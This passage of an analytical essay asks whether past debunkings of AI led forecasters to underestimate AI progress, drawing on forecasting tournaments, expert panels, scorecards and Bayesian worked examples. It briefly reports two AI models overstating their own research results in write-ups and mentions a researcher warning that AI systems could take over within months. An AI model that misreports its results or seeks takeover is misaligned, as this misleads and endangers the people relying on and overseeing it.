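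His forecast about the Millennium problems was further off, though less than it first appears. He put the chance at 15%, not zero, and because people worked on both proofs, his prediction that AI would solve none of the problems alone is still correct on a strict reading. He based the forecast on what he thought research requires and his own experience with the models, and did not give any past debunking as a reason.

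Olson's link to the October correction is documented, but her conclusion was too vague to test. No expert appears to have said explicitly that, because GPT-5 had only looked up old solutions, AI could not solve open problems. Some readers probably did draw that conclusion, but Bloom had given them no grounds for it.

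## Debunkings that held, and the record of forecasts

The eight cases so far came from a search for underestimates, so they can't show how often sceptics are wrong. Many sceptics have been right for years at a time. Several large sets of forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome provide a fairer sample than a list of famous mistakes.

### Doubts that held

Speech recognition disappointed its supporters for decades. In the 1990s many researchers thought that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls with some embarrassment that he made such promises himself. Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". People who doubted the systems of the 1990s were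 right about them, but nobody could have predicted from those systems' failures what a different technology would do.

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, based on raters who judged one sentence at a time. Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare whole articles, and they preferred the human versions. A sentence can look fine alone but use a different name for something than the sentence before it. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professionals mark the errors in newer systems' translations, and the human translations were still clearly better. The criticism lasted partly because it was about a testing method, which can exaggerate the quality of new systems as easily as that of old ones.

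Geoffrey Hinton, whose network had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) therefore counts the forecast as a failure. The headcount shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't measure who reads scans more accurately. Hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read scans more accurately, for example because doctors ordered more of them.

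The carmakers who promised self-driving cars by 2020 were wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. But one of the forecasters it quotes notes that the operator Waymo grew about 8.5-fold between March 2024 and March 2025. With growth that fast, someone who rightly doubted the promises for 2020 could easily be wrong to doubt similar ones for 2030.

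A more recent doubt concerns AI's ability to do AI research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The finding is two months old and covers only one method, so it may not hold up as long as the others, but it is good evidence about the two models tested.

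### How selection affects a scorecard

AI Forecast Ledger's issue of 15 August 2026 lists twelve forecasts, five of them settled. Four of the five failed, all by overestimating AI. One was Hinton's. In the others, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In the one that succeeded, Eliezer Yudkowsky bet fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

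The site sets out to record "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are mostly bold ones, so its one success in five is not a fair measure of AI forecasting in general. Of the seven predictions that were still open, only Yann LeCun's, that human-level AI was about a decade away, clearly came from a sceptic. A quiet forecast of moderate progress would not get onto such a list whether it came true or not. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is openly one-sided. It sorts predictions into only two groups, false and still open, and so leaves out any that came true. Its first entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

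Sceptics' mistakes are just as easy to find. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. Between 2023 and 2025, yearly revenue rose from $135 billion to $201 billion at Meta, from $307 billion to $403 billion at Google's parent company, and from $228 billion to $305 billion at Microsoft.

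Luu also faults Zitron's reasoning. Zitron's evidence of decline at Meta seems to have been an outside firm's estimate of how many people use Facebook, and Meta's own figures show no such sustained fall. The talk's claims were about business and were not based on a debunking of an earlier AI system, so they are not an example of a blind spot. In 2022, Luu had checked predictions by well-known futurists, who tend to err in the other direction, and found both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong.

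### The 2022 tournament and the 2024 survey

A fair record needs questions fixed in advance and forecasters who can't withdraw their answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had both. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

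| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower than the experts'. The superforecasters gave the gold medal about a 1 in 43 chance, and the experts about 1 in 12. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and the four outcomes in the table are not independent, since one unexpectedly good generation of language models would improve all of them. The four results should therefore be counted as closer to one or two surprises than to four.

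AI researchers' forecasts were worse for research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

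### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it asks a panel of 339 experts for forecasts and for the reasons behind them, and it puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. One of the first concerned FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The best score so far, which the forecasters could see, was 19%. Their median forecasts were these:

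| By the end of | Experts | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | |

More than three-quarters of the experts forecast too low a score for 2025. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and the best model passed that more than four years early. However, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has revised the problem set, so the 2026 scores may not be on quite the same questions. OpenAI, which helped pay for the benchmark, also has exclusive access to some of the problems. These points probably explain only a small part of the gap between the forecasts and the scores.

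Other forecasts were also too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected AI to score 23% on a competitive programming benchmark by the end of 2026. That was well above every group's average forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

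The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Some of the low answers reflected the prize rules rather than doubt about AI. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published, and many forecasters thought this wait alone made an early date almost impossible.

The panel's well-known 23% figure is also easy to misread. It is the experts' estimate of what share of the panel would call progress by 2030 rapid. The first version of the report described it as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected.

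One group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by the newsletter AI Digest, most of them its own readers and followers. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
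| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters got FrontierMath almost exactly right, though they had a better starting point than the LEAP panel because the survey mentioned that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24%. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain their success, since those who expected machines to overtake workers only after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, although the difference was not significant. Even this group forecast only about half of the companies' actual revenue.

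### Who underestimated AI most

Comparing the groups' forecasts gives a rough test of whether debunkings cause underestimates. AI experts know the field's embarrassments firsthand, and some of them did the debunking, while most superforecasters and members of the public had no part in it. If the memory of debunkings were the main cause of low forecasts, the experts' forecasts should have been the lowest.

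The experts' forecasts were usually the highest. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts with a clear link to AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. The superforecasters were much closer to the experts, expecting less progress in 26% and more in 4%. In the rest, including FrontierMath, the two groups' forecasts were about the same. The gap between superforecasters and experts was larger in the 2022 tournament.

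Comparing different kinds of expert may be more informative. Computer scientists presumably know more than economists about benchmarks that turned out to reward the wrong thing, yet they did not expect less progress than economists did. Of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert, 7.8% showed a significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 5%.

This evidence is limited because experts also know more about recent progress, which should raise their forecasts and could hide any lowering effect of the debunkings. Outsiders can also pick up a debunking from a headline, as many did with the Apple papers on reasoning. But the comparison shows that people can badly underestimate AI without having debunked anything, so other causes must be at least partly responsible.

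### Other explanations for low forecasts

One possible explanation is default caution, the habit of expecting little change without strong evidence. This works well in most fields. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

The tournament's questions on climate technology suggest that superforecasters are cautious in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting less progress than the experts made the superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Caution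 explains the difference between the two groups better than a lesson learned from chatbots, which would hardly make forecasters less optimistic about hydrogen. It does not explain why both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI.

Forecasters may also have misread the growth curve. Todd admits to this mistake, and says he did not fully appreciate that on a steady curve of this kind a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The effect is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If p is the share of problems solved, then:

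odds = p / (1 − p)

The best FrontierMath score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. The odds therefore went from 0.0104 to 0.41, which is growth of about 30% a month. A forecaster in August 2025 could have assumed either that the score would go on rising by two percentage points a month or that the odds would go on growing by 30%:

| Date | Two points a month | Odds growing 30% a month | Actual score |
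|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 37% | 54% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 92% | 94% |

Extrapolating in a straight line was more accurate over the first four months, but extrapolating the odds was far more accurate over the whole year. A forecaster with no doubts about AI could therefore have missed the progress of 2026 just by extrapolating in a straight line. But the odds method is unstable. Starting from the 19% that the panel saw in the spring, it would have predicted 74% for the end of 2025.

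Todd's other explanation is that he expected progress to return to a slower trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. By the end of the year he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that. Many of the experts who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath reasoned similarly, thinking the fastest progress was already over.

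Debunkings usually teach that a high score does not prove the ability being tested. Someone who has absorbed that lesson could predict scores correctly and still expect little from AI on unsolved problems or in real work. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, as someone who doubts how much benchmarks mean, not how fast scores will rise. The other explanations for experts' underestimates instead predict that the scores themselves will surprise experts, as they surprised most of the LEAP panel.

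Doubt about what the scores meant did influence forecasts about unsolved problems. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Daniel Litt had argued much the same. Debunkings teach people to look for such gaps, but Todd does not cite a debunking as his reason.

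The panel's written reasons are more direct evidence. Experts who expected little from driverless cars often cited past disappointments, and one called the technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising and snail-like progress". Another dismissed company leaders' forecasts by recalling how long Musk had been talking about autonomous driving. These experts openly used past failures to judge new claims. But a broken promise isn't quite a debunking, and their forecasts are for 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to say they were too low. On FrontierMath, where forecasts did prove too low, experts commonly cited the flattening curve, a shortage of training data and the design of language models.

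Researchers could do more to separate these explanations. They could mark every passage that cites a past failure in the 1.7 million words of reasons the panel's forecasters have written, then check whether its writer went on to make larger errors than others with the same information. A better test would be an experiment in which half of a group, chosen at random, read about a sound debunking before forecasting. If their forecasts were lower than the other half's for newer AI systems but not for hydrogen, the debunking would be the cause. Researchers could also track how forecasters revise their predictions. Those who had misread a curve should improve after a few more data points, while those who distrust the scores have no reason to change their minds because of another score.

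### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier at around the same time, after a report by the evaluator METR. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the main revisions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, and now expects it by 2030. Christiano, who had lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, warned that AI systems could take over within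 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

The forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late, but the new dates are unconfirmed because none of the predicted events has happened. Forecasters who reacted to the same report also don't provide independent evidence for the new dates. They changed their dates because of new evidence, not because they reconsidered an old debunking. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and Patel mainly on the results in mathematics.

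Even the best of the bold forecasts have tended to predict events too early. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and he found that developments company leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This fits both the August scorecard, on which the leaders failed, and the surveys, in which nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred.

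### Which doubts survive

Some people expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, become far more capable than people soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. Williams affectionately calls them "crazy", but he thinks the recent record favours them over many of their critics. He is sceptical only about the speed and scale of these changes, and writes that even the strongest sceptical arguments are not objections to the direction these people predict.

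One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so he defaults to caution. The same caution probably contributed to the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast, which Williams himself counts against the sceptics. He admits none of his arguments is decisive, and he wants society to take seriously the possibility that he is wrong.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the LEAP report, set out a related position in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Epoch AI's test of AI research does not fit that distinction well, because the models failed at a task on which progress was easy to measure.

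Pieraccini begins with the broken promises of the 1990s, yet he calls large language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing. He has a narrower doubt about the popular belief that a team of AI agents can do more than one agent. He tested this on planning a trip and found that a single agent did as well as the teams when given the same amount of computing. He has not yet published the details, but he tested current systems before he doubted the claim.

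The evidence on how fast AI's effects will spread is mixed. Radiologists kept their jobs and driverless cars came late, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But the revenue of AI companies, which depends on people finding a use for the technology, grew faster than even enthusiasts had predicted. The LEAP panel's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

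## How much a past debunking should count

Forecasts can be too low for many reasons, so a debunking deserves blame only where there is evidence that somebody relied on it. That evidence varies a good deal across the eight cases:

| Case | What the debunking showed | What changed before the later system | Who relied on the old lesson | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | A program can seem to understand when it doesn't | Models learned from text instead of following hand-written rules | Marcus, writing about LaMDA in 2022 | Documented; he flatly denied that LaMDA was intelligent, but was only "not sure" that such systems would matter much to AI's future |
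| Perceptron | One layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain tasks | Backpropagation could train hidden layers | Minsky and Papert in 1988; many AI researchers in the 1970s | Documented for 1988, plausible for the 1970s |
| Statistical methods | Early statistics and dictionaries could not translate well | Faster computers and millions of translated sentences | The COLING reviewer of 1988; Wilks in 1992 | Documented for both |
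| Loebner Prize | Short conversations reward tricks | Language models learned to imitate people well | No prominent expert | None found |
| Clever Hans | Models got high scores by using shortcuts | Pretraining on general text | Papers that cited failures from 2017 | Documented, mostly in passing remarks |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Hand-written facts were hopeless; early models made absurd mistakes | Models picked up unwritten facts from text and improved with size and training | LeCun in 2022; papers that cited Bender and Koller | Documented, clearest for LeCun |
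| Puzzle tests | Models failed altered or enlarged puzzles | Companies trained models to reason at length | Marcus in 2025 | Documented, but the forecast is unresolved |
| Erdős problems | Ten "solutions" were already in print | Stronger models and more computing for each problem | Olson; possibly Litt | Documented for Olson, who made no testable forecast; plausible for Litt |

Luck partly determines how strong the evidence looks. Historians know the COLING reviewer's reasons only because Jelinek printed part of the review two decades later, and hardly anyone has published the reviews that neural network papers received in the 1970s. Machine translation also has a useful witness in Yorick Wilks. In *Developments in MT Research in the US* (1993), he conceded that IBM's approach had done better than many sceptics believed it could. In *Machine Translation: A Hybrid View* (IEEE Expert, 1996),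 he wrote that Chomsky's arguments had held back empirical methods for 30 years, "for some reason no one can now remember". Wilks admitted that he had been hostile to linguistics, so he was not a neutral witness.

In most of the documented cases, the critics knew what had changed but did not ask whether it made the old lesson irrelevant. Minsky and Papert knew about backpropagation when they predicted that it would not work well on large networks. LeCun knew that nobody types facts into a language model one by one. A year after he helped to test BERT, Linzen cited failures that predated pretraining.

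### Four kinds of error

The most common error is to cite an old result as if it described new models. It is also the easiest to correct, because anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test. This error appears in the papers that Bowman collected, and the COLING reviewer similarly relied on a verdict from 1950.

Extending a proof about one design to other designs is a harder mistake to spot, because the proof itself is correct. In the 1988 essay that Daily Papert reprints, Papert blamed the misreading of *Perceptrons* on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that could do everything, which led people to judge each mechanism as simply good or bad. He and Minsky had sometimes needed years to prove or disprove a single hunch about perceptrons, and he said this left him with a deep respect for how hard it is to be sure what a computer system can do. Yet that same year they repeated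 their unproved guess about large networks.

People can also reject a test for good reasons and then ignore what later systems do on it. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that this happened to the Turing test, and that critics largely abandoned it once language models began to pass. The dates do not support this, because Hayes and Ford wanted to retire the test in 1995, when no program was close to passing. There is also little sign that the test's bad reputation later led experts to misjudge chatbots.

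The last error is to mistake a definition for a prediction, as some readers did with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Gilestro complains that under definitions like this, no performance can count as evidence of intelligence. The complaint is fair when someone uses the definition to dismiss a performance. But a definition can be useful for other purposes, and this one misled people only when they used it to predict which tasks a model would fail.

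LeCun's mistake about the table doesn't fit any of these exactly. It is closest to extending a proof, except that it extended the expensive failure of Cyc's hand-written facts rather than a theorem.

### What a bad record does to a new claim

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a history of false claims should matter. Suppose a company announces that its new model has some ability, such as solving a certain kind of research problem. Before the announcement, you thought there was a 20% chance that a model like this would have it. Companies announce success 90% of the time when the ability is real and 60% of the time when it is not. The second figure is high because many past claims were false. The probability after the announcement is:

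P(ability | claim) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and companies would announce success for 180 of them. Companies would also announce success for 480 of the 800 that lack it. Of these 660 announcements, 180 would be true.

The announcement has raised the probability only from 20% to 27%, so a sceptic is right not to be impressed, but it is still an increase. If companies announced success 90% of the time whether or not the ability was real, the probability would stay at 20%. It would fall only if companies were more likely to announce success when the ability was missing. A bad record therefore makes a claim weak evidence for the ability, but not evidence against it. Other facts about a claim can lower the probability. For example, if a company with a real proof would have published it and this one has published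 nothing, the missing proof is evidence against the ability, while the company's history is not.

Suppose the announced models then take a test of fresh, unpublished problems. A model with the ability passes 70% of the time, and one without it passes 5% of the time, so 126 of the 180 real successes and 24 of the 480 false ones pass. A model that passes therefore has an 84% chance of having the ability (126/150), and one that fails still has about an 11% chance (54/510).

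A pass raises the probability so much mainly because the problems are new. If the answers were already online and models without the ability could pass half the time by reproducing them from memory, a pass would raise the probability only to 34%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a model's test result depends only on whether it has the ability, but they illustrate what debunkers contribute. Bowman accepts that people are rational to distrust new good scores after so many have led to disappointment, and recommends better benchmarks as the remedy. If better checking cut the rate of false announcements from 60% to 10%, an announcement alone would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 69%. Careful debunking can therefore make later claims more believable if it changes how companies behave.

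### When one system's failure bears on another

A debunking may also show that an earlier system, A, lacked the ability. How much this says about a later system, B, depends on how alike the two are in whatever made A fail. Let p be the probability you would give B if you had never heard of A, and let r be the probability that B has the same flaw. If the flaw is enough to make any system fail, then:

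P(B has the ability) = (1 − r) × p

With p at 20% and the same announcement and test as before, the results are:

| Chance that B shares A's flaw | Before the announcement | After the announcement | After passing the fresh test | After failing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 27% | 84% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 70% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% | 30% | 1% |

A debunking should thus make people much more doubtful of a closely related system, even after a good test result, but only if the two systems are similar in ways that bear on the flaw. A chatbot with a new script shares ELIZA's inability to reason about what users say. A network with a trained hidden layer can compute XOR, which a perceptron can't, even though the two are built from much the same units. Later readers can estimate r if a debunker explains why a system failed, but they have to guess if the debunker only lists its wrong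 answers.

Sometimes people misjudge what an AI system is doing, as Domingos suggested when he compared LaMDA with ELIZA in The Daily Beast's *Stop Saying That Google’s AI Is Sentient, You Dupes*. That lesson still applies to later systems, because people still read feelings into friendly sentences, but it applies poorly to proofs and translations, which other people can check.

People can easily count the same debunking twice. Kevin Weil's false post about the Erdős problems gave them a good reason to trust OpenAI's next announcement less, which affects the 60%. But it gave them hardly any reason to lower the starting 20%, because GPT-5 had not tried and failed to solve the problems.

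Failures also carry over to later systems less reliably than successes. Bowman points out that developers deliberately try to repeat a model's successes in its successor and get rid of its failures.

### Saying what failed, and trying it again

Bowman proposed a rule that applies only to reports of failure. Anyone who reports that a model failed a test should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He modelled this on Bender's rule that researchers should name the language they studied. Such reports should also give the date of the test, because the best available model soon changes.

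Few papers follow such a rule. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the text of about a quarter of the papers in their audit, and only 18.4% of those reported when the test took place. The figure was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. Of the full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. To show how much such details might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor took a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and applied nine downgrades, such as an older model or no tools, which lowered it to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also changed the model, so the total drop is only illustrative.

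Naming the model and the date takes one sentence. The 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose takes more work, and journals would have to enforce it. Narrow statements are also less useful to a doctor or an official who wants to know what AI can do now. A recent date doesn't guarantee that evidence is reliable, either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that a 500-day-old study may still be the authoritative source on what happened in a past trial, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if its makers left out how they ran the model. It recommends updating only the conclusions that depend on the newest systems.

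Publishing sooner would also help. Gabashvili compared the age of models in preprints when the preprint appeared with the age of models in journal articles when the journal received the manuscript. The models in preprints were 109 days younger on average. She suggests publishing evaluations in numbered versions that researchers can update. The drawback is that more findings would circulate before anyone had reviewed them.

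Rerunning the tests that old systems failed is the most direct way to find out whether a debunking still applies to new ones. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with their block puzzles within a week of o1-preview's release. Bowman wants shared software and leaderboards that would repeat the tests for known weaknesses almost automatically whenever a new model appears. But running large models costs money, and old questions leak into training data. A tester who repeats only the failed tests will also miss anything that got worse, as Davis and Marcus pointed out, so the rerun has to include tests the old systems passed.

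### New problems and commitments made in advance

The best way to check whether a model has memorised the answers is to give it new problems. The First Proof team used questions whose answers it had not yet published. This largely solved a difficulty raised by Gilestro, who thinks it nearly impossible to prove that a problem was absent from the training data. He calls the worry about memorisation "unfalsifiable by design", but researchers can test it. Gilestro himself describes how those who tried Gemini on the Erdős problems searched its reasoning for signs that it had retrieved a solution.

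He has a better argument against the idea that models only memorise. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates that its training text was 30 to 100 times larger, so it cannot have stored all of that text word for word. But it could have stored the solution to a famous problem, so new problems are still needed.

To test a system on new problems, specialists have to give up results they could have published and then referee the answers. The problems also lose much of their value once they are public, so these tests are small. With only ten problems, one lucky or unlucky question changes the score by ten percentage points.

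Gilestro also wants critics to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them, which would make it harder to dismiss each success after the fact. But critics can choose a bad test. In 1979 Hofstadter would have named chess, and he would then have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent. Companies can also train a model for the exact task a critic has announced. Critics should be free to withdraw a test, as long as they explain what the system's success revealed about the test and name a better one.

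Recorded forecasts serve the same purpose for judgements about the future, and let readers compare confidence with results. But they take years to become useful, and people tend to choose questions that are easy to score. Critics who publish probabilities also risk public embarrassment that vaguer colleagues avoid. Bowman hoped that researchers could improve such forecasts with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance. He noted that these had mostly predicted how well models guess the next word, rather than what they can do.

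### Fair tests for people and machines

A comparison between people and machines is fair only if both get a comparable chance to show what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows this idea from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, even though their poor hand control hides it. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar. Although he was only one animal, his failure was better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak.

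Firestone describes three ways to make such tests fairer, illustrating each with an experiment on programs that recognise images. One is to give the programs human limits. Programs make absurd mistakes when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice, which seems to prove that machine vision works quite differently from ours. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, it took larger changes to cause these mistakes. A picture of a cat altered in this way also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

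The second is to put people under the same limits as the machine. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the program more often than they would have by chance.

The third is to adapt the task separately to people and to programs. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but the experimenters had selected the pieces by testing people. With pieces selected by testing the program, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

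Some failures persist despite these precautions. Nine image networks scored at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone concluded that this difference between the networks and people was deep, because neither human eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain it. That conclusion is reasonable for those nine networks. But the experimenters wrote of a "fundamental inability" in a whole class of networks, which a fair test of nine examples cannot establish by itself.

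Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models and identify three things that can hide an ability. First, the test may demand an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns them. Second, the model may have too little computation. One experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about glow sticks not fitting into jars. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Third, another process may interfere, as when a network has learned a general method for a kind of addition but still produces answers it memorised earlier.

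According to Millière and Rathkopf, examining the model's internal workings is the most direct way to find out which of these happened. That takes skill, and outsiders usually cannot do it with a company's private model.

Researchers may also hold machines to a standard that real people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds by an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher does this by expecting a model to get every sentence right while excusing people's mistakes as tiredness. The Apple team came close to it when it assumed, without testing anyone, that changing the names in a school problem would hardly ever cause people to make mistakes.

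Matching the conditions takes time and can hide what matters to users. A bank's customers will not write worked examples into their prompts, so they need to know how the model performs without such examples. The best solution is to report both what the system can do with skilled help and what it does without it.

### The cost of being wrong

Overclaiming can lead people to rely on systems that fail where failure is dangerous, while underclaiming leaves people unprepared for systems that work, whether they do good or harm. Bowman argued that society will struggle to plan for powerful AI if researchers misdescribe what AI can already do. He added that accuracy matters even if fears of catastrophe are unfounded, because those fears could divert money and lead to rules that stifle useful research.

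*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using language models in public deliberation, defends underclaiming as a reasonable counterweight to vendors' promises. It also argues that underclaiming has limited value, because critics concentrate on current systems and on examples chosen to make them fail. Underclaiming may keep the average opinion about right, but it is of little use to someone who hears only one side.

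It is better to estimate the probability honestly and let the costs decide what to do. Suppose that ignoring a real ability costs M and acting on a false claim costs F. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If M is three times F, the threshold is 25%. A security team deciding whether to fix old software before an AI system can attack it might face this threshold, and the 27% probability based on the company's bare announcement would be just enough to justify the work. If F is three times M, the threshold is 75%. A hospital considering letting a model read scans without a radiologist should probably require at least that much, so it should wait until the model has passed the fresh test.
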